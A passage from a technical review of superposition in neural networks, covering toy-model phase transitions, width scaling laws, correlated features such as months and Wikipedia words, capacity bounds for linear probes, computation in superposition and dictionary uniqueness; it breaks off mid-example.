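The toy model's hidden layer has no privileged basis, so a feature with its own dimension doesn't need its own neuron. In a separate experiment on neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They used 10 features and five neurons, and kept the best of 1,000 trained networks at each level of sparsity. When features were common, neurons tended to be monosemantic. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds. However, the network doesn't need a ReLU in the hidden layer to rebuild the input, and when they allowed constants there, it used them to keep the neurons positive, so that the ReLU had no effect.

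The opposed pair also suggests which features should have their own dimension when some are more common than others. Suppose feature 1 has importance 1 and is active with probability p₁, while feature 2 has importance v and is active with probability p₂. Storing them as a pair costs (1 + v)p₁p₂/6, and dropping feature 2 costs v(p₂/3 − p₂²/4). If feature 2 is rare, both costs are nearly proportional to p₂, so its exact frequency hardly matters. The pair is better when

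v > p₁/(2 − p₁).

A feature that is active on half of all inputs should therefore have its own dimension unless the other feature is at least a third as important. For a feature that is active on one input in 1,000, sharing is better if the other feature is at least about one two-thousandth as important. A dedicated dimension is better mainly for common features that are much more important than the features that would otherwise share it. If most features of text are rare and independent, as in the toy model, few of them should have their own dimension.

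## The optimal solution with many features and with the correlations of real text

Pentagons and opposed pairs appear when a few features share a few dimensions. A language model has thousands of dimensions, and judging by the dictionaries for Claude, up to a few hundred features may be active on one token. Each feature then receives interference from many others, and the combined interference behaves much like random noise. The best arrangement depends mainly on how much harm this noise does compared with dropping features.

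### Ten thousand independent features

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the toy model of Elhage and colleagues at this larger scale. The n features are equally important and independent, and each is active with the same probability p, so k = np features are active on average. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 2. The networks had between 1,000 and 65,536 features, and the main example has n = 10,000 and k = 50.

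Narrow networks split the features into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. Features in the first group had vectors of substantial and nearly equal length, while those in the second had vectors of almost zero length. With more dimensions, the first group grew until it included every feature. Guo and colleagues describe this as a continuous phase transition from partial to full representation. In the main example, networks with 350 or more dimensions represented all 10,000 features.

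The networks represented more than d features both before and after the transition. At d = 350 there are about 29 features per dimension. The feature vectors have nearly equal lengths and cover the space almost evenly, so each feature has a capacity of about 0.035.

Giving each of d features its own dimension can't be optimal here, because the network can always add a dropped feature by representing it in the direction opposite to one of the d features. With p = 0.005, this removes an error of 0.0066 and adds only 0.00003 from interference.

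### Noise and the critical width

To explain the transition, Guo and colleagues used an approximation that divides the features into two groups. The r features in the first group have vectors of equal length and share one constant. The other n − r features have no vectors. The interference on a represented feature is a sum of many small terms, so they treated it as Gaussian noise with a mean of zero.

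The variance of the noise depends on how much the vectors overlap. For r vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between two different vectors is at least

(r − d) / (d(r − 1)).

This limit, the Welch bound, follows from the matrix of inner products between r vectors of length 1. The diagonal entries add up to r and the rank is at most d, so the squares of all the entries add up to at least r²/d. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of r and dividing by the number of remaining entries, r(r − 1), gives the bound. For three vectors in a plane it is ¼, which the triangle achieves, since its cosines are all −½. When r is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/d, and random vectors nearly achieve it.

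Guo and colleagues assume that the network reaches the bound. If all 10,000 features have vectors and 50 are active, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.43 at d = 350 and 0.24 at d = 1,000, compared with an average signal of 1.

Because 9,950 of the 10,000 features are inactive on a typical input, the network mainly needs to prevent false readings. A negative constant lets the ReLU remove most of the noise, but it also lowers the readings of active features. Longer vectors can correct this on average but not for every value, so weak features still come out too weak and strong ones too strong.

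When k is large but much smaller than n, the average loss per feature is approximately

(k/n) [⅔ f² D/d + (4/3)(1 − f)], with D = k ln(n/k),

where f = r/n is the fraction of features that the network represents. The first term is the error on represented features. It grows with f² because each additional feature brings its own error and also interferes with the others. The second term is the cost of dropping features. The loss is lowest at f = d/D, or at f = 1 once d reaches D, which makes D the critical width in this approximation.

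| Width d | d when n = 10,000 and k = 50 | Features represented | Loss relative to dropping every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½D | 132 | 50% | 75% |
| D | 265 | 100% | 50% |
| 2D | 530 | 100% | 25% |
| 4D | 1,060 | 100% | 12.5% |

Far below the critical width, the loss is nearly proportional to k and depends little on d. Above it, the loss is inversely proportional to d and grows roughly as k². The expression k log(n/k) also appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

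The two-group solution is an approximation, which Guo and colleagues checked by training networks. This does not prove that the trained networks are optimal or that the best arrangement has two groups. The simple formula is accurate only if ln(n/k) is much larger than 1, and in the main example ln(n/k) is just 5.3. When they instead solved the two-group approximation numerically, its predictions for the loss and r agreed well with the trained networks. Repeated training runs from different starting weights gave almost the same results.

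The trained networks did slightly better than predicted in the full-representation phase. Large positive interference was rarer than under a Gaussian distribution and large negative interference was more common, which lowers the loss because the ReLU removes negative interference. The advantage shrinks as d/n falls. Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which the vectors kept their random initial directions and only their common length could change. The loss depended on width in much the same way, so this trend doesn't require any particular geometric shape.

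Features of text differ greatly in frequency. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others while keeping k fixed, networks represented the rarest features last. Full representation therefore required more dimensions, but the loss was lower at any given width. Common features shared less of the space with other features and received less interference. The two groups remained distinct as long as the frequency of the i-th most common feature fell no faster than about 1/i, roughly as word frequencies do in ordinary text. With much steeper distributions, the groups merged, and vector lengths varied continuously from the most common feature to the rarest.

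### Loss and width in language models

If this picture applies to language models, their loss should fall predictably as they become wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, compared two possibilities. In weak superposition, a model represents only the most common features, with little overlap, and its loss depends on how common the remaining features are. For example, if the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i^1.5, the total frequency of features beyond the first d, where d is the model's width, falls as 1/√d, so halving the loss takes four times the width. In strong superposition, the model represents all the features, and their squared overlaps average about 1/d. The loss is then inversely proportional to d for a wide range of frequency distributions.

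Liu, Liu and Gore looked for signs of strong superposition in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia). They examined the output layer, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and found that the loss fell with model width d roughly as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of ±0.04 in the exponent. They also converted DeepMind's scaling law for its Chinchilla models into a relation between loss and width, which gave an exponent of 0.88. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1.

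However, a vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the output vectors have to overlap whatever the model does with its other features. The Welch bound alone forces their average squared cosine to be close to 1/d or higher. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support this interpretation of the output layer but don't show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics.

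Wider models usually have more layers too, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate. In their position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) propose a general account of scaling that treats the two separately. They argue that loss falls inversely with width because of superposition, and inversely with depth because the layers average out each other's errors.

Sarkar and Deka, cited by Guo and colleagues, also found some evidence of a critical width when they trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below this width, the narrow models' loss levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features. The critical width also grew as k log(n/k). This result is the closest match so far between the partial-representation phase and a language model, though a floor in the loss doesn't show directly which features a model dropped.

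### An argument against superposition as a complete theory

Another objection comes from scaling laws. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) starts from the finding that a transformer's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters and very little on its shape. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so with the same number of parameters, a model twice as wide can have only about a quarter as many layers.

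Suppose model A has 40 layers of width 1,000 and model B has 10 layers of width 2,000. They reach the same loss on the same data, so Katta assumes they learn the same features, say 4 million. If each model divides them equally among its layers, A has 100,000 features per layer, or 100 per dimension, while B has 400,000 per layer, or 200 per dimension. According to Katta, compressed sensing implies that the number of features per dimension depends on how sparse the features are, so B's features would have to be sparser than A's. But sparsity is a property of the data, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition is not a complete theory of how models represent features, or equally good models don't learn the same features.

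The argument has two weak points. First, compressed sensing sets only an upper limit on how many features can share a layer, so a layer may hold fewer. In the networks that Guo and colleagues trained, the same 10,000 features fit into either 350 or 1,000 dimensions with the same sparsity. Second, a feature can be present in several layers, because the residual stream carries what earlier layers wrote forward to later ones. In the extreme case where every layer holds all 4 million features, the wider model is less crowded than the narrow one.

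Katta considers features spread across layers, but argues that they would remove the conflict only if the number of features grew faster than the number of neurons. This follows if neurons are the scarce resource and both models use them fully, which nobody has established.

The premise that a model's shape hardly matters may also need qualifying. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The depth that gave the lowest loss grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.46. They also point out that a table of overlaps between feature vectors describes the toy model well but doesn't directly describe what a network with many layers does.

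### When features occur together

All the results so far assume that features are independent. Guo and colleagues tested only a mild departure from this, in which the number of active features varied more from input to input. The critical width and the loss above it both rose. But every pair of features was still equally correlated, whereas real text has groups of related features. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely but barely changes the probability of "barometric".

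Such correlations can change which arrangement is best, even in the smallest case. Suppose two rare features share one dimension, and each is either 0 or 1. Each is active with probability p, and when one is active, the other is also active with probability c. If the features are stored as an opposed pair, with vectors 1 and −1, they cancel when both are active, and the network recovers neither. Without constants, the loss is 2cp. The network can instead store only their average, as in the solution that McGrath found for common features. The average is exact when both are active and off by ½ for each feature when only one is, so the loss is (1 − c)p.

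The shared vector is better when c is above ⅓. For independent features, c equals p, so the opposed pair is far better when the features are rare. If two words appear together half the time, the opposed pair has twice the loss of the shared vector. In the shared arrangement, each feature contributes only half of its own reading, and interference from the other feature supplies the missing half when both are present.

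*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference and explains when a large network can use it. If correlations confine the data to a subspace of d dimensions, a linear network with d dimensions can rebuild every feature exactly, even if n is much larger than d. Otherwise, the best linear network keeps the d principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. In both cases, the squared lengths of the feature vectors add up to d.

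A network that relies on its ReLU to filter out interference needs a vector of length about 1 for each feature it represents. If it represents all n features, the squared lengths add up to about n, compared with about d, the number of dimensions, for the linear solution. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the filtering solution's total is ten times the linear one's. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is often used in training, therefore favours the linear solution. The smaller weights are worthwhile only if d components capture most of the variation in the data, so the argument applies best to strongly correlated features.

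Prieto and colleagues tested the theory on 12 artificial features arranged in a circle, like the months. Each sample had a hidden position on the circle, and features close to that position were more likely to be active. They trained linear networks and ReLU networks with up to 12 dimensions.

With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU networks placed the features around a circle, as the linear ones did. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged the features in opposed pairs. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can form opposed pairs on perpendicular axes. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared. The same correlations can therefore lead to different arrangements, depending on how many dimensions the network has for its features.

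### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They selected the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common function words. Each input was a "bag of words" for 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that recorded which words appeared but not their order or how often they occurred. The network was the same ReLU autoencoder as in the toy model, trained on 1.6 million inputs. The researchers still knew exactly what the features were, but the correlations came from real text.

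With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar vectors. Verbs, personal names and sports terms formed separate clusters, and a science cluster contained smaller ones for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they became distinct again when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about vector lengths. Similar clusters also appear in dictionaries for language models, and they are hard to explain if the best arrangement always minimises overlap.

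In Wikipedia, "January" appears more often with "December" and "February" than with "August". Principal component analysis of the month data alone, without any network, arranges the months in a circle in calendar order, and their vectors in a network with 1,000 dimensions had the same arrangement. A linear decoder could recover the months, explaining 98% of their variance, even though no two of their vectors were perpendicular.

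This may explain the circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models. Co-occurrence alone can produce a circle, so finding one doesn't show that the model calculates with angles or that months are a single two-dimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues therefore think these circles are compatible with features that each have one direction.

Other structures arise because a task needs them. In another experiment, a small network learned to predict the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still learned their coordinates. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers replaced everything except the coordinates in the city vectors with average values, but fell to 22% when they removed the coordinates. To distinguish these structures from those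 that correlations produce, the researchers suggest checking whether a structure matches how often its features occur together.

The evidence from transformers is more limited. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103 to list the words that had appeared so far in the text, and found both the clusters and the month circle in its activations. But this task requires the model to store many words at once, much as the autoencoder does, while a next-token predictor may discard words it no longer needs.

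### What geometry can reveal about interference

Ivanov and colleagues call interference structural when features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week may do. They call it incidental when unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In their example of structural interference, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it.

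They recover such groups from the eigenspaces of WWᵀ, which are perpendicular subspaces, one for each distinct eigenvalue. A feature vector may have components in several eigenspaces, and two features can interfere only in the eigenspaces they share. In the example, the eigenvalue is 1.5 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the line. If a feature lies in a single eigenspace, its capacity is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue.

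This method applies to any weight matrix, even if the capacities don't add up to d. If they do, the eigenvalues can sometimes determine the shape. For example, d + 1 vectors of equal length that cover d dimensions evenly must form a simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. With more vectors, researchers need the full pattern of inner products to tell the possible shapes apart.

Geometry alone can't always show whether interference is harmful. In the toy model, three sparse, independent features can form a triangle, with a ReLU to remove the interference. Now suppose that exactly one of the three features is active on every input, and that the vectors have length √(2/3). Adding a constant of ⅓ to the reading of feature 1 gives

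⅔x₁ − ⅓x₂ − ⅓x₃ + ⅓ = x₁,

because x₂ + x₃ = 1 − x₁. The network rebuilds all three features exactly, and it doesn't need the ReLU. The directions and capacities are the same in both cases, but the interference is an error in one and carries useful information in the other.

The linear solution of Prieto and colleagues is also a problem for this method. When a network keeps exactly d principal components, every eigenvalue of WWᵀ is 1. All the features then lie in a single eigenspace, so the eigenvalues can't separate months from medical terms, even if each group forms a clear cluster.

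### Features that the optimum does not keep apart

With rare, independent features, the best networks spread the vectors out as evenly as the dimensions allow. Correlations change this arrangement most for words too rare to have much space of their own. Prieto and colleagues' network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages it explained more than half of the word's variance, because the band members' surnames and other related words raised its reading. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU usually kept its reading at zero.

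Similarly, the word "Christmas" on its own produced a reading of only about 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" supplied much of the rest. When all the months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled, so a list of months didn't produce a false reading of "Christmas".

After the ReLU, the output for "Beatles" may still be close to monosemantic, because it is high mainly when the word is present. The direction itself is less specific, since its inner product with the activation vector also rises for a passage that mentions only the band's members. The network relies on this overlap. Adding more of the "December" vector would also raise the reading of "Christmas", even with no other words present. An experimenter might mistake this side effect for a failure to separate the two features, but it is part of a good solution for this network.

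How far a network separates features depends on their frequency and on the number of dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, the month vectors became nearly perpendicular, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in numerical order. In a network with 800 dimensions, they counted a word as represented if its reconstruction scored at least 0.5. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. More than half of the 10,000 words apparently scored below 0.5.

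Words that the network represented poorly still clustered by meaning, even when Prieto and colleagues included only words for which it explained less than 30% of the variance. The network had placed these words along directions that many related words shared, but they had too little space of their own for it to distinguish them reliably. A rare medical term may therefore have a vector near those of other medical terms even if the network can't distinguish it from related ones.

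## How many features fit in a layer and can still be read out

In Prieto and colleagues' 800-dimensional network, most of the represented words needed a nonlinear decoder. The number of features that fit in a layer therefore depends on the decoder. It also depends on whether the decoder must work for every combination of active features or only for nearly all of them.

### Nonlinear decoding

Suppose that a layer stores n features by adding up their directions, and that at most k of them are active. Because n is larger than d, infinitely many lists of feature values give the same activation vector. Compressed sensing chooses the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that, with suitable directions, this choice is correct for every input with at most k active features, and that the number of dimensions needs to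 be only about

k log(n/k),

up to a constant factor.

In the example with three features at 120 degrees and the values 1, 0.4 and 0, this method recovers the weak feature that the ReLU lost. The three directions add up to zero, so the values 1 + t, 0.4 + t and t give the same vector for any t. If the values can't be negative, their sum is smallest at t = 0.

The formula reflects the number of possible active sets. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, so recording which ones are active takes about 340 bits. A layer could in principle pack these bits into very few numbers if it didn't have to add up directions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code that needs only 2k numbers, the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the index numbers of the active features and positive at all others. But with 20 active features out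 of a million, a coefficient can be as large as 10²⁴⁰ while the polynomial's value at an inactive feature may be only about 10²⁶, so the slightest rounding error would ruin the code.

### Linear probes that work on every input

A neuron in the next layer can't search through lists of feature values, so Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs if a separate linear probe has to read the value of each of n features to within ε. The probes have to work for every input with at most k active features, whose values can be anything from −1 to 1. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough, and that one proportional to (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

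To show that k² log n is enough, they use random directions. Every coordinate of every direction is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and each direction also serves as its own feature's probe. The inner product of two such vectors exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so if

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ)),

all the overlaps stay below μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Each active feature then changes the reading of any other feature by less than μ, and k of them change it by less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε. The square of k appears because the overlaps have to shrink in proportion to 1/k, and halving the overlaps takes four times as many dimensions.

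The proof of the lower bound starts with the n × n matrix of inner products between every probe and every direction. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every group of n/(4k + 1) features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other feature by more than ε/k.

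One such pair does little harm, but Turán's theorem from graph theory implies that if every large group contains such a pair, there must be many of them in total. Some probe then responds this strongly to at least 2k other features, and at least k of these responses have the same sign. On an input where exactly those k features are active at full strength, the probe reads more than ε for a feature that is absent.

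Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't remove this limit. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for features that are either 0 or 1, where a probe only has to give higher readings when its feature is present than when it is absent. A function that never decreases, such as ReLU, can't separate these readings if the inner product doesn't already separate them.

Even so, for fixed k and ε, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The limit on how many features can be active at once is much tighter.

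### Probes and directions can differ

Writing directions can overlap, as with "cat" and "happy", as long as each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. Showing that a crowded space forces some directions to overlap therefore does not prove the lower bound.

Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case. They start with unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ, u and w, all nearly perpendicular to each other. Feature i has the direction aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u and the probe bᵢ = cᵢ + 3w. Any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 because they share the large component 3u. Each probe is nearly perpendicular to u, so it still gives about 1 for its own feature and about 0 for every other, even though its cosine similarity with its own feature's direction is only about 0.1.

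This arrangement makes the vectors about three times as long and the small remaining overlaps up to 16 times as large, so the proof needs up to 256 times as many dimensions to keep the error the same. If all directions and probes have length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must point almost the same way as its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. Without this length restriction, the angles between writing directions don't show how much the features interfere.

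### Reading almost every input correctly

The worst input activates k features that all push one probe the same way. On most inputs the pushes partly cancel, and the total grows roughly as √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, used this to prove a much lower requirement. The active set is fixed in advance, the directions are random vectors of length 1, and the feature values can follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the directions. Without other noise, the interference on one feature then exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this probability over all n features shows that every reading is accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

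d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

This grows as k log n. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials at each of many settings, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. An estimate that treats the interference as Gaussian came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

To compare the two kinds of guarantee, take a million features, of which 20 are active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%. For one fixed active set, the formula gives

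d = (2 × 20 / 0.5²) × ln(2,000,000 / 0.01) = 160 × 19.1 ≈ 3,060.

For every input, the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs overlaps below 0.5/20 = 0.025, which gives

d = (2 / 0.025²) × (2 ln 1,000,000 + ln 100) = 3,200 × 32.2 ≈ 103,000.

The second figure is about 34 times as large. A factor of 20 comes from replacing k with k², and the remaining factor of 1.7 comes from controlling the overlap of every pair of features.

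The 1% failure probability means different things in the two calculations. In the worst-case calculation, it is the chance of drawing a bad set of directions, and after a good draw the probes work on every input. In Vompa's calculation, it is the chance that the readings fail for one particular active set, so random directions may fail on 1% of all sets, which would be about 4 × 10⁹⁹ sets of 20 features. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million raises the requirement only to about 4,500 dimensions.

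The figure of 103,000 is sufficient but not necessary. Applying Vompa's inequality to every possible active set and combination of signs at once shows that about 43,000 random dimensions are enough for all inputs. The average-case figure is closer to the true requirement. Li and colleagues derived sharp thresholds for random directions and features that are either 0 or 1. Below these thresholds, some readings almost certainly fail. Their formulas are exact only in the limit of large k, so the values for k = 20 are approximate.

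| Method of reading | Formula for d | k = 20, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoding, typical inputs | 2k ln(n/k) | 430 |
| Linear probes with the best shared threshold, typical inputs | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln n))² | 1,200 |
| Linear probes with a threshold of ½, typical inputs | 8k ln n | 2,200 |
| Linear probes, 99% guarantee for a fixed active set | (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) | 3,060 |
| Linear probes, all inputs, random construction | (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ)) | 103,000 |

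The best threshold is above ½ because a million inactive features produce more extreme readings than 20 active ones, making false positives a greater risk than missed features.

In the average case, doubling the number of features raises the number of dimensions needed by only about 110, but doubling the number of active features doubles it. A layer with 4,096 dimensions, as in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, could hold a million features with about 26 active at full strength. The dictionaries for Claude averaged up to 300 active elements per token, but interference depends on the sum of the squared feature values, so many weakly active features may interfere no more than a few strong ones.

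### Testing a particular set of directions

Vompa's guarantee applies to random directions. Vompa calls the link to language models speculative because a trained network has one particular set of directions, which may be far from random. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) start with a given set of directions and features that are either 0 or 1. They use each feature's direction as its probe, then add a constant and apply a ReLU. They ask when the output is positive for exactly the active features.

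Their worst-case test compares two easily calculated readings for each feature. When feature i is absent, its highest possible reading is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps with other features. When it is present, its lowest possible reading is its squared length minus the total size of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A threshold that works for every input exists if and only if, for every feature, the lowest reading when present is larger than the highest reading when absent. The three features at 120 degrees have no positive overlaps. With two features active, the readings are at most 0 for an absent feature and at least ½ for a present one, so a threshold fits between them. With three active, the lowest reading for a present feature is also 0, so no threshold works.

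In larger layers, the worst-case limit on k is roughly √d. If every pair of directions forms the same angle and n is much larger than d, the limit is about √d/2, or 32 features in 4,096 dimensions, though such arrangements exist only for certain values of n and d. For randomly chosen active sets, k can be as large as about d/log n if the directions, random or not, cover the space evenly and no two overlap much. Both results assume that each feature's probe is the same as its writing direction, so they don't cover the more general pairs that Garg and colleagues allow.

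### Computing with stored features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. The simplest example is the AND of two features, such as "in French" and "is a question", which is 1 only if both are present. A million features have about 500 billion such pairs. Li and colleagues' results imply that about 3,200 dimensions are enough to read every one of these ANDs correctly with one inner product and a threshold, on typical inputs with 20 active features. But computing the ANDs this way takes a separate neuron for each one. *Compressed Computation* (2025) therefore treats the limited number of neurons and weights as a separate constraint from the limited space for storing features.

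*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how neurons can share the work of computing ANDs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both "in French" and "is a question" reads out the AND of those two features. If both are present, all these neurons are active. If two other features are present instead, few of these neurons are active, because few subsets contain all four features. For a fixed number of active features, about √n neurons are enough to compute the ANDs of all pairs of n features, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the inputs themselves are in superposition.

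Longer computations are harder because errors carry over from each layer to the next and can grow exponentially. *Circuits in Superposition 2* finds that the main source of error in its multi-layer construction is activity leaking from active circuits into inactive ones. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce the errors after each step. With these layers, a network of width d can carry out a computation with about d^1.5 features at each step, again apart from logarithmic factors, provided few are active at once.

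Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reach nearly d² features and prove that no network can do much better on the problems they study. Their construction gives each AND its own random group of neurons and sends both input features there. Applying thresholds after each stage removes the errors completely. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher capacity to this error removal.

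A counting argument limits how many features a layer can compute. Suppose a network must rearrange n features into a given order, and the same architecture must be able to produce any order with the right weights. There are n! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so specifying most orders takes at least about log₂(n!) bits. For a million features, that is 18.5 million bits. If the weights form one square matrix with 8 bits per weight, the matrix needs at least 1,520 rows and columns. In general, a layer with d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features.

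Adler and Shavit prove this limit for inputs with just two active features, and for such inputs storage takes very little space.

| Features | Dimensions for linear reading with two active features | Neurons for an arbitrary rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 310 | 1,520 |
| 1 billion | 420 | 60,000 |

The storage figures use Vompa's formula with the same error and failure probability as before. Going from a million to a billion features increases the space needed to store them by about a third but multiplies the number of neurons needed to rearrange them by about 40. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network can compute.

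Their lower bound doesn't depend on the activation function, and it still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. But the bound is for arbitrary rearrangements and arbitrary lists of ANDs, and a computation with a simple pattern may need far fewer weights. Their construction becomes impractical as the number of active features, k, increases, because the number of neurons grows by a factor of about k2ᵏ, which is about 21 million for k = 20. Hänni and colleagues' construction avoids this exponential growth but supports fewer features at a given width.

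### Capacity and what training does with it

These results show that suitable directions and weights exist, but not that training finds them or that the loss rewards a network for using them. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a small network to compute 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. When training minimised the squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and did not learn the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network learned all 100 about equally well. The network could therefore share its neurons among all the features, but the squared error did not reward it for doing so.

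A trained network can also store more features than the guarantees for accurate reading allow. The toy networks of Guo and colleagues used 350 dimensions to represent 10,000 features, with 50 active at once. Vompa's formula requires about 5,800 dimensions for an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%. The results are consistent because training minimised the average error, which allowed many readings to be inaccurate.

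A successful reading also doesn't prove that a model uses the feature. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its input features linearly readable when few features are active. For any two features, some neurons have input weights of the same sign for both, and others have weights of opposite signs. Neurons with matching signs respond more strongly on average when both features are present, so a probe that adds their activations and subtracts the others' can read the AND. If a probe can read "a question in French" from a language model, it may therefore be reading a by-product of the model's weights that no later layer uses.

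## Whether the set of features is unique

The capacity results assume a known set of features and directions, but a researcher studying a trained model must infer both from its activation vectors. If a different set of directions could produce the same vectors just as sparsely, the researcher could not tell from the activations alone which set is right.

Without sparsity, other directions always can. Write the activation vector as h = Az, where the columns of A are the feature directions and z lists the feature values. Then for any invertible n × n matrix R,

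h = Az = (AR)(R⁻¹z).

Suppose an activation vector equals Az, where the columns of A are feature directions and z lists the features' values. For any invertible matrix R, the directions in AR and the values R⁻¹z produce exactly the same vector. However, most choices of R turn a list with a few nonzero values into one with many. Only those that reorder or rescale the features keep every sparse list equally sparse, and these changes are harmless.

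### How sparsity fixes the directions

Suppose three features have perpendicular directions in three-dimensional space, and two of them are active at a time with varying strengths. The activation vectors then fill three planes through the origin. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The other two directions can be found the same way, so knowing the planes is enough to find the features.

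Hillar and Sommer proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) that the same reasoning works when n is larger than d. They require that two different lists of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, never give the same activation vector, which means that any 2k directions must be linearly independent. The three directions at 120 degrees satisfy this for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because a₁ + a₂ = −a₃ and the theorem allows negative values.

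Under this condition, and with enough varied examples, the dictionary is unique. Any other dictionary of n elements that reconstructs every vector from at most k of its elements has the same elements, except for their order and scale.

The proof is short for k = 1. Each example lies along one feature's direction, so the other dictionary must have an element along that direction too. No two features can share an element, because their directions would then be parallel. For larger k, the examples with a given set of active features span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough examples, some k elements of the other dictionary must span the same subspace. Intersecting such subspaces isolates the individual feature directions.

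If the examples are random, k + 1 examples for each possible set of k active features are enough to determine the features. Any k examples lie in some k-dimensional subspace, but k + 1 random examples almost never do unless they all have the same active set. With ten features and two active at a time, 135 examples suffice, three for each of the 45 pairs. With a million features and 20 active, the same rule gives about 9 × 10¹⁰² examples. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds with far less data in computer experiments.

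*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that the set of features can be unique even if most combinations of features never occur. For each feature, the active sets that contain it must have no other feature in common. For example, 400 features can be arranged in a 20 × 20 grid, with each row and each column as one active set. These 40 combinations are enough, because a row and a column share only one feature. The proof still requires an enormous number of examples of each combination.

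Their theorem also covers noisy data and dictionaries with too many elements. When the data is noisy, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise. In the grid example, each element beyond 400 can prevent the recovery of at most one feature, so a dictionary with 410 elements must still contain at least 390 of the original directions.

### The same dictionary with different coefficients

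Two training runs could learn the same directions but assign different features to the same text. Suppose a plane has four dictionary elements, (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which for simplicity are not scaled to unit length. The vector (2, 1) can be written using two of these elements in several ways, including 2(1, 0) + (0, 1), (1, 0) + (1, 1), and 1.5(1, 1) + 0.5(1, −1).

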